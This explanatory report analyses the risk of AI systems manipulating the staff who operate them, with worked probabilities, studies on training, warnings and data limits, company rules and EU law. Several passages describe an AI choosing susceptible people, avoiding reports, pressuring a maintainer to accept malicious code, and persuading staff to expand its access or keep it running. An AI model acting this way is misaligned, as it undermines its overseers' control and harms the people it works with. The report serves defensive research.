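If one person's decision is enough to cause serious harm, an average can understate the danger. Suppose an AI system tries to influence 500 people, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of being swayed. The chance that at least one is swayed is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 63%

So a system that fails with almost everyone could still be more likely than not to succeed at least once. If tailoring raised the chance of success with each person by a tenth, to 0.22%, the chance of at least one success would be 67%. If tailoring doubled the chance with each person, to 0.4%, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%.

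The 0.2% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight experts, who disagreed widely about how effective such persuasion would be.

To add the tailoring gains from earlier experiments to this calculation, suppose that people's readiness to give way follows a bell curve and that the system sways only those above a high cut-off. Moving everyone up by 0.02 standard deviations, roughly the gain in the British conversations, would raise each person's chance to about 0.21% and the total to 65%. Moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations, the much less certain estimate from the GPT-4 debates, would nearly double each person's chance and raise the total to 86%. The British estimate is more precise, and it suggests that an ordinary profile would make little difference.

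Tailoring could still matter if it had a very large effect on a few people. Suppose it raised one person's chance from 0.2% to 50%, perhaps because of something in her past, and had no effect on the other 499. The chance of at least one success among the 500 would rise from 63% to 82%, but the average chance would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

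#### Failed attempts and warnings

The calculation may overstate the danger because it assumes that each attempt is independent. If a system uses the same bad argument on everyone, it may fail with all 500 people for the same reason. The system also gets only as many chances as there are people who can make the decision alone, so requiring two people to agree would reduce the danger.

Colleagues can also warn each other. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a suspicious message, the chance of at least one report from 500 people would be about 99%. The real chance per person may be higher than 1%. In the financial problems used in Sabour and colleagues' study, 13% of people who talked to the agent with a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29% of those whose agent also had the tactics. But people who notice something odd may not report it, and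 a report helps only if it arrives before somebody else has given in.

Levy and colleagues describe how, during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but failed because people were vigilant.

#### Choosing whom to approach

A system could approach fewer people to avoid such reports, and personal knowledge may be most useful for choosing them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that workers collected personal details early, partly to decide whether a target was worth pursuing. The workers dropped targets who had little money or remained doubtful.

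Suppose a system could identify ten people who each had a 5% chance of being swayed. If it approached only them, it would have about a 40% chance of swaying at least one. If each person still had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of any report would fall from 99% to about 10%. The system could send all ten the same message, so the tailoring gain would be zero even though it had effectively used personal knowledge to choose them.

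Using simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to select which people to manipulate. Most experiments on tailoring can't measure how much this selection would help with real people, because the researchers choose the participants and assign them to conditions at random. But a system that works with the same 500 people every day could learn from ordinary conversations who tends to approve requests without checking them.

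## Training people to resist

An organisation could try to train its operators to resist manipulation. It could teach them to recognise common tactics, such as false urgency, or have them practise resisting weakened examples of manipulation, a method called inoculation. It could also have them consider which pressures and loyalties might affect their judgement, such as a debt, a bereavement or a strong attachment to a church.

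The evidence on these approaches comes from fake emails, adverts, quizzes and short chatbot conversations, not from operators deciding whether to trust a system they work with every day.

### Anti-phishing training

The closest workplace evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Each month for eight months in 2023, every employee received a simulated phishing email. Employees in the four training groups who clicked the link saw a page or an exercise about spotting such emails, while those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

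On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. After statistical adjustments, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

The benefit was small partly because people mostly ignored the training. Over half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a static page of advice did no better. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the people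 who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a static page.

Other trials have found everything from harm to a large benefit. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues showed half of a company's employees a training page if they clicked on a simulated phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the half without training. In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain's team found that training helped, but emails warning staff about the consequences of clicking worked about as well. The training may therefore have helped mainly by serving as a reminder.

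*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Employees received regular simulated emails with immediate feedback, and their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. The researchers acknowledge they couldn't fully rule out other explanations. The San Diego results show how much click rates can change simply because one month's email is easier to spot than another's.

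Even effective phishing training might not help an operator much against manipulation by her own AI system. Phishing emails often have a suspicious feature, such as an odd sender address, but the system's messages really do come from the system. She also expects to act on many of them.

### Practising on weakened examples

William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. He proposed that people who learn to answer a weakened argument will be better prepared for a stronger one. For example, an operator might read a made-up message in which a system falsely claims that her manager has approved a request, and then work out how she would check the claim.

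*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes using inoculation to teach people about AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains. They found that inoculation worked in various settings and also protected people against arguments that the training hadn't covered. Such training can also be cheap to deliver. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million users in YouTube's advertising slots.

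Many studies measure only whether people recognise manipulation, which doesn't show that they make better decisions. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* comes closer to measuring decisions. In that study, inoculation made people less accepting of a disinformation video and less willing to share it. But the researchers measured what people intended to do, and didn't test whether correcting the video afterwards would have worked just as well.

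The protection also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Text and video inoculation could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that strengthened memory of the training helped restore the effect. In earlier work by Maertens and colleagues, the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months but lasted three when people took repeated tests.

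If operators' protection fades at a similar rate, an annual course would leave them with little protection for most of the year. Short monthly exercises would probably work better, although they might learn to recognise the exercises instead of the manipulation.

### Knowing one's own pressures

People who know what appeals to them may find it easier to notice when someone is using it to influence them. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested this with adverts for beauty products. Half targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half targeted introverts. In the first experiment, 284 women judged whether each of ten adverts targeted someone with their personality.

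Women who had first completed a questionnaire about extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had answered an unrelated questionnaire. In a second experiment, completing the questionnaire helped even when people didn't see their score, but reading a description of extraversion did not help. People seem to have needed to think about themselves, not just learn which trait the advertisers were using.

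The task was easier than an operator's would be, because the women knew that the adverts targeted personality and the questionnaire covered the trait being targeted. An operator wouldn't know whether a system might appeal to her faith, her professional pride or an old failure at work. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also measured only whether people could spot the adverts that targeted them, not whether those adverts persuaded them less.

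Operators could still try a similar exercise by privately writing down what would make it hard for them to refuse a request. They should not give the answers to their employer or type them into an AI system, because a collection of staff members' debts, griefs and loyalties would give a manipulator a better profile than any in the persuasion experiments.

### Short lessons

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) reports that a three-minute lesson improved people's performance on security-related tasks. The lesson taught 76 people to pause before acting on a request and check it through another channel. Another 75 people had a lesson of the same length on ordinary computer security. On the 18-question quiz that both groups then took, the first group averaged 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of about one and a half questions.

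The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0017), but the quiz closely followed the lesson. One question described an email from a chief executive asking for gift cards, and the best answer was to check in person or through official channels. 80% of the trained group chose this answer, compared with 65% of the other group. On the awareness questions, which are closest to recognising manipulation, the gain was 4.2 points and not statistically significant.

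Aydin, an independent researcher working alone, tested people immediately after the lesson and asked what they would do, rather than observing them in a real situation. Aydin's later paper, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), cites the experiment as confirmation that such measures make people less susceptible to manipulation by AI. That overstates the result, because nobody in the experiment talked to an AI that was trying to manipulate them.

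*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested what people chose when a chatbot tried to persuade them. First, 274 Americans either watched a video on the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The second group predicted the next word, wrote persuasive messages and learned how models use emotion and personal details. A chatbot that adapted to each person's demographics then tried to get them to donate to charity, give money for no particular cause, or choose a certain hotel.

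The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would lower an even chance to about 37%. The result is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 66%, so the benefit could be very large or close to nothing. The study also doesn't show whether the tutorial protects people against tailoring specifically, because Fan and colleagues didn't test it against a chatbot that lacked the demographic information.

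### Telling people what they face

Warnings take less time than lessons, but their effect depends on their content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of people who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far their views moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, this belief made little difference if the message matched the reader's personality.

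Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 when they received no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the label and also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. Their views moved by 6.3 points.

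The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to one. An operator knows this too, so a reminder would help her little, but learning the system's purpose could help her substantially.

Operators can't always learn that purpose, because a company can disclose the instructions it gave a system but not a goal it doesn't know the system has. A more general warning might be enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take, in addition to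 the general warning, had no detectable extra benefit.

That estimate averages the percentage reductions across topics. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100, from an average of 8.4 without a warning, which is closer to a quarter than a half. People who have just read a warning may also report smaller changes because they don't want to seem gullible. This experiment and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's each tested a single conversation, but an operator who sees the same warning every morning may stop noticing it.

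#### Warnings about tailoring

Warning people that a message is tailored seems to help much less. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), British participants saw political adverts that either matched or didn't match their openness to experience. Half the matched adverts came with a pop-up warning. The table shows how much more persuasive participants found the matched adverts on a five-point scale, and how much the warning lowered those ratings.

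| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched adverts | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no practical effect. However, their test counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and 0.126 points is more than half the advantage of matching in each study. The warning removed an estimated 12% to 37% of that advantage, and only the 37% reduction was statistically significant. So the warning clearly failed to remove the advantage, but it may have reduced it a little.

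The pop-up may have had little effect because people already know that political adverts are trying to persuade them. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that some people took the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them.

Ratings can also fall without any change in influence. In Wei and colleagues' headset experiment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the measurements, but there was no matching drop in how far their opinions moved. The lower ratings always came from the second half of the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain them.

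### Accurate arguments

Training people to notice tricks may do little against an AI system that argues accurately and knows the subject well, because information seems to account for most of AI's persuasive effect. An operator could learn to recognise flattery, guilt and false urgency, but still approve a harmful request because the system gave her a dozen true facts and left out one that mattered.

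Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment partly answers this objection. They instructed their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and telling people its purpose still halved its effect. People who knew the purpose also reported arguing back more in their minds. So a warning that doesn't identify a trick can still make people more resistant to an informative argument.

More resistance isn't always better, though. If the system is right about a fault, a suspicious operator might refuse a badly needed repair. Neither warning experiment tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving operators a mix of sound and harmful recommendations, warning half of the operators, and checking whether the warning made them reject more of the harmful recommendations but no more of the sound ones.

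Training might also help by getting people to pause and consult someone even when nothing seems wrong. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which encourages people to stop and pay attention to a message, made them less susceptible to phishing than rule-based training or no training. An operator who pauses has time to look for any fact the system left out, and a colleague may already know it. But a colleague who reads only the system's summary could be persuaded by the same selective account.

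Even good training would leave a large organisation exposed. If each of 500 people has a 0.2% chance of being swayed, the chance that at least one will be is 63%. Cutting each person's chance by a tenth, roughly the relative reduction in the San Diego trial, would lower that figure to 59%, and halving each person's chance would lower it to 39%. Training therefore can't replace rules that work even when someone fails to resist.

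### The same training for everyone

An employer that screened out religious operators, or gave them special warnings about appeals to faith, would be discriminating against them by treating them as security risks because of their religion. There is also no evidence that either measure would work. Sarkar and Coppock found no clear sign that religious people are more easily swayed by religious messages, and no experiment has shown that believers are more easily manipulated by AI.

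Special warnings for religious employees would also require the employer to record who belongs to which religion, and an AI system could later use that record to manipulate them. The warnings could make these employees less willing to report a suspicious message, since a report might seem to confirm that they are easier to manipulate. Colleagues without a religion would miss training that they might need just as much.

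Past behaviour is a poor guide to who needs training. In the San Diego trial, 56% of employees clicked on at least one simulated phishing email, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven clicked on the eighth. Ho and colleagues conclude that training only the people who fail a test misses many who will fail later.

The fairer approach is to give every operator the same training, with examples of appeals to faith, family, politics, grief and professional pride. Each person can then consider which of these might affect her, without having to tell her employer what she believes.

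## Limits on data, model behaviour and single-person decisions

An operator who fails to notice manipulation may still be protected if the system has little data about her, if its developer has trained it not to manipulate people, or if she can't make the decision alone. Each defence blocks a different step between personal data and a harmful decision, so one can still work when another fails.

### Keeping personal details out of work systems

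An employer can start by withholding information the system doesn't need. A system that schedules maintenance needs the dates when an engineer is away, but not the reason, such as a funeral. The employer could give it only the times when people are free or busy, and block its access to personnel files and leave requests. Because language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, the employer could also stop the system from searching the web for staff members' names.

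Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, present a training programme for engineers and ethics reviewers. Its long list of possible safeguards includes collecting and processing only the data needed for a stated purpose, and preventing personalisation that exploits users' vulnerabilities. They tried the programme in eleven sessions but did not measure what participants learned, and the safeguards are untested suggestions.

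They also propose identifying vulnerable users, partly by analysing how they behave over several sessions, so that the system can give them extra protection. This might help someone in a crisis on a public chatbot, but it could make matters worse in a workplace. It would produce a record of which operators are easiest to influence, and the AI system might be able to read it.

Separate accounts for work and private life stop a work system from seeing what an operator asks a chatbot at home. They don't help if she discusses private matters on the work account, as the nurse in Lachman's example did when she told her employer's chatbot about her divorce. An employer can ask staff not to do this, but people under stress at work may well talk to whatever chatbot is open on their screen.

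The employer can also turn off the system's memory or clear it at the end of each project. Not storing information is more reliable than deleting it, because Jarin and colleagues found that some information survived deletion in all five consumer assistants they audited. An employer could test its own system the same way, by giving it an invented fact, deleting the fact, and later asking questions that would reveal whether the system still had it.

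#### The cost and the benefit

A system without memory is less useful because it may suggest restarting a server that the engineer restarted yesterday, or explain something she has known for ten years. A reasonable compromise is to let it store information about the work but not about the people doing it. It could keep a shared log of faults, attempted repairs and past decisions, which staff could read and correct. An operator who wanted a simpler explanation would then have to ask for one each time.

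Limits on data would probably do little to make the system's arguments less persuasive. Personal information accounted for only about 5% of the effect in the British conversations. The system could also still adapt during a conversation. If an operator mentioned her church in the morning, the system could use this until the end of the session, even if it kept no data overnight.

Data limits should do more against blackmail, which requires a secret, and against a system that chooses whom to approach. Choosing people is harder to prevent, because the system may still see work records that show who approves requests without checking them. One answer is to hide the approver's identity. The system would send its request to a queue, and whoever was on duty would reply anonymously, so the system couldn't tailor the request to a particular person. Approvers' writing styles might eventually identify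 them, and some decisions need a proper discussion, but routine access requests could be handled this way.

### Company rules on manipulation

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the red-line principles of its *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind its products, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged.

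The word "targeted" suggests that manipulating a single operator could break the rule, even without a mass campaign. But the rule is a promise about how people may use a model, so it applies more clearly to a person who manipulates others with the model than to a model that manipulates someone on its own. Other parts of the new document are more relevant to the second case. According to Mowshowitz, a new section tells the model to support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised.

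The new version also has a section on context, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as explaining how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Some of OpenAI's examples come close to the problem of tailoring:

- A user is comparing job offers and has previously said that predictable hours matter. The model may take this into account if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it, as reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026).
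- A user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should describe what supporters and critics think, and not silently slant the answer towards Democrats.
- A user asks for a chicken pad thai, and the model finds a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. It should ask whether to add a note to the order, instead of ignoring the allergy or acting on it without asking.

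By the same reasoning, a system that learned from an operator's calendar which church she attends could ask whether to keep Sunday mornings free, but shouldn't rewrite a safety argument to suit her faith without telling her. But OpenAI also wants models to use context gracefully. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using it "silently or naturally" when possible, and the operator may not be able to tell this tact from covert tailoring.

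CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's, which uses a written "constitution" to guide its Claude models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Companies that build products with Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests.

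Anthropic also tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This seems a good test for appeals to religion. A system could explain a fault to an operator with a familiar parable, provided it could tell her why it chose one, but it couldn't choose the parable because she trusts people who talk that way and then hide that reason.

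#### Whether models follow the rules

A company's models may not follow its published rules. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new document. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative techniques even when researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. Training can also work against a rule. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, and it learned whom to manipulate.

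Companies can monitor what their models do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment testing and close monitoring of behaviour among the safeguards for models the company uses internally. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

An employer could also log conversations and have someone review them for manipulation, as Prégent and Grinbaum recommend for sensitive uses. They note that logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. The log would include anything an operator says about her bereavement, so the employer should store it where the AI system can't read it and only a few people can.

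### Manipulation in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish frameworks for severe risks that set the capability levels at which they take extra precautions. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* included persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi recalls that the first framework's highest threshold, "Critical", required content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

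That threshold would have been a poor guide to the danger to operators, because a system could fall far short of it and still sway the one person whose approval it needed.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. The company's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In its announcement, it said it would deal with persuasion through the *Model Spec*, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but didn't accept that this excuses the company.

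Of OpenAI's three replacements, only the *Model Spec* directly addresses a model that manipulates its own operator. The other two concern what customers do with the model. However, the 2025 framework named "undermining safeguards" as an area for research, which might include a model that persuaded its supervisor to skip a safety check.

The framework is changing again, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 update when it assessed its newest model in *Path to Astra*, and it doesn't seem to have published a replacement since. It is unclear whether the new version will cover persuasion again. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has concentrated on weapons and on AI that automates research.

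#### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) links the experiments with Gemini 3 Pro to the new level.

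The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a capability level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for models at this level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

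This level applies less to operators than its name suggests. Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to cause harm. It requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally, not when its own staff use it. It considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by staff. These measures don't address a model that acts on its own.

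Google covers that possibility under misalignment. It tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Those assessments include high-risk internal use and can lead to measures such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. But the definition concerns stealth and awareness of its surroundings, and a model could be very persuasive without being especially stealthy.

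According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk, the latest version of the framework is an improvement overall but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An employer buying a model therefore has to take much of Google DeepMind's assessment on trust.

### Requiring a second person

Many organisations already require two people to approve a large payment. The same rule can protect decisions about an AI system, such as whether to give it access to payment records. Suppose again that each person has a 0.2% chance of being swayed. If two people decide independently and both must agree, the chance that the system sways both is:

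0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, or 0.0004%

Over 500 decisions, a single approver would again leave about a 63% chance of at least one bad approval. With two independent approvers the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.000004)^500 ≈ 0.2%

This is a far larger reduction than training is likely to achieve. The second person protects the decision whether the system persuaded the first by using her faith, her divorce or a very good generic argument.

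#### Two people who rely on one system

The calculation assumes that the approvers' mistakes are unrelated. If both read the same AI-written summary of a fault, both will miss any fact it omits. The second approver may also see the first signature and assume that someone has already checked. Martin and Mercer warn that a system with a long record of accuracy might get a single very damaging lie past its users. That record would reassure both approvers.

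The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the second person becomes more likely to repeat the first person's mistake.

| Chance that the second person is swayed if the first has been | Chance of both per decision | Chance of at least one bad approval in 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (independent) | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.002% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 63% |

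Even a 10% chance makes the risk about 50 times as high as with independent approvers. A workplace should therefore keep the two judgements separate. The second approver could read the original error logs instead of the summary, avoid discussing the request with the system, and decide before learning what the first approver thought.

Using a different AI system for the second check could also help. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's outputs, much as employees can notice when a colleague behaves oddly. This works best if the models make different mistakes, since two models trained on similar text might both accept the same bad explanation.

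The system shouldn't be able to choose the second approver either. Suppose it has swayed one person and can then ask 20 colleagues in turn until one agrees. Its chance of finding a second approver rises from 0.2% to about 4%. The chance of at least one bad approval in 500 decisions also rises from 0.2% to about 4%. Assigning the second approver by rota would prevent this, as long as a refusal ends the request instead of passing it to the next person.

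Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly tested people one at a time, so they don't show how independent two colleagues would be in practice.

#### Which decisions need two people

A second approver also blocks some sound requests. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of them, about 10% will fail when both must agree. It makes sense to require two approvers only for decisions that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse.

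Any authorised person should be able to shut a system down alone, but restarting it should require two people. If shutdown also required two people to agree, the system could keep running by swaying either one of them, which would roughly double its chance of success, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

Separation of duties goes further by giving different parts of a task to different people. The operator who works with the system every day might request more access for it, but someone else would control that access. Martin and Mercer describe how an AI system might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise. This would be harder if the manager hadn't spent months in friendly conversation with the system. Martin and Mercer also recommend designing systems to limit "privilege creep", in which access accumulates because nobody removes it, but they caution that access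 controls are never completely secure.

#### Waiting and reporting

A waiting period gives an operator time to check a claim or talk to a colleague. Some of the persuasive effect may also wear off, although most follow-ups measured this after weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about waiting overnight. The system shouldn't be able to keep arguing its case during the wait. Urgent repairs would need an exception, which a manipulative system could try to exploit by inventing an emergency. Emergency access should therefore be narrow and expire automatically.

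Reporting can protect people whom the system hasn't approached yet. Suppose it approaches 500 people one at a time, and each has a 0.2% chance of being swayed and a separate 1% chance of reporting the attempt. If the first report stops the system immediately, the chance that it sways someone first is about:

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.01) ≈ 17%

Without any reports it would be 63%. If 5% of people reported the attempt, it would fall to about 4%. These figures assume a fast response. A report that nobody acted on for a month would achieve very little.

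People are more likely to report an attempt to manipulate them if they don't expect punishment or embarrassment, especially if they have already given in. Martin and Mercer list confidential reporting channels among the usual safeguards against human insiders, and think similar measures could work for AI. If a system used an operator's miscarriage or loss of faith to influence her, she should be able to report that it used something personal without saying what it was.

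### What European law covers

Several European Union laws deal with manipulation or with data about religion, but not all of them apply to a system an employer uses internally.

| Law or code | What it restricts | Does it reach an internal work system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Yes, but the article doesn't list religion |
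| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Use of personal data, with extra protection for religious belief | Yes |
| Digital Services Act and political advertising rules | Targeting adverts using sensitive data | No |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Severe risks from the most capable models | Only through the model's developer |

#### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers organisations that use these systems as well as those that sell them.

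Because of the harm requirement, some manipulation of operators may be legal, such as when a system tricks an engineer into granting access that it never misuses. However, the ban does not require the supplier or the employer to have intended the harm, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to do so.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Religion isn't on the list, but the Act's introductory text gives religious minorities as an example of people whose social situation may make them vulnerable. In a mostly Catholic country, the ban might therefore cover exploiting a Baptist's faith but probably not a Catholic's. Both could still rely on Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone.

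Another part of Article 5 prohibits AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule would normally stop an employer in the EU from giving a chatbot its operators' heart rates so that the chatbot could adapt to their moods, as Wei and colleagues did with volunteers.

#### Data about faith and personal history

The GDPR treats data revealing religious belief as a special category, along with data on health and political opinions. Organisations may process it only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee may feel unable to refuse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a system that inferred an operator's religion from her calendar could be processing protected data.

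Most of a person's history isn't covered by the stricter rules that protect data about religion. A bereavement, a divorce or a lost promotion is usually ordinary personal data. The employer still needs a lawful reason to use it and may use no more than its purpose requires. This difference in protection doesn't match the risk from AI well, since knowing about a past failure at work could help a persuader more than knowing someone's denomination.

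The advertising rules are stricter but narrower. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data, including religion. A separate regulation, which has applied since October 2025, prohibits such profiling in online political advertising. A workplace assistant that argues for more access is neither an advertiser nor an online platform, so these rules don't cover it.

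#### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to describing the danger to operators. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its description includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting, conversations over several turns, and exploitation based on protected characteristics. The code is voluntary and its commitments apply to model developers, so it places no duties on employers.

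AI companies' own staff may have less protection from manipulation than people who use finished products. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. A company that uses a model for its everyday internal work has probably put it into service, but the Act's ban on manipulation may not protect an engineer who is testing an unreleased model. The GDPR would still protect her personal data.
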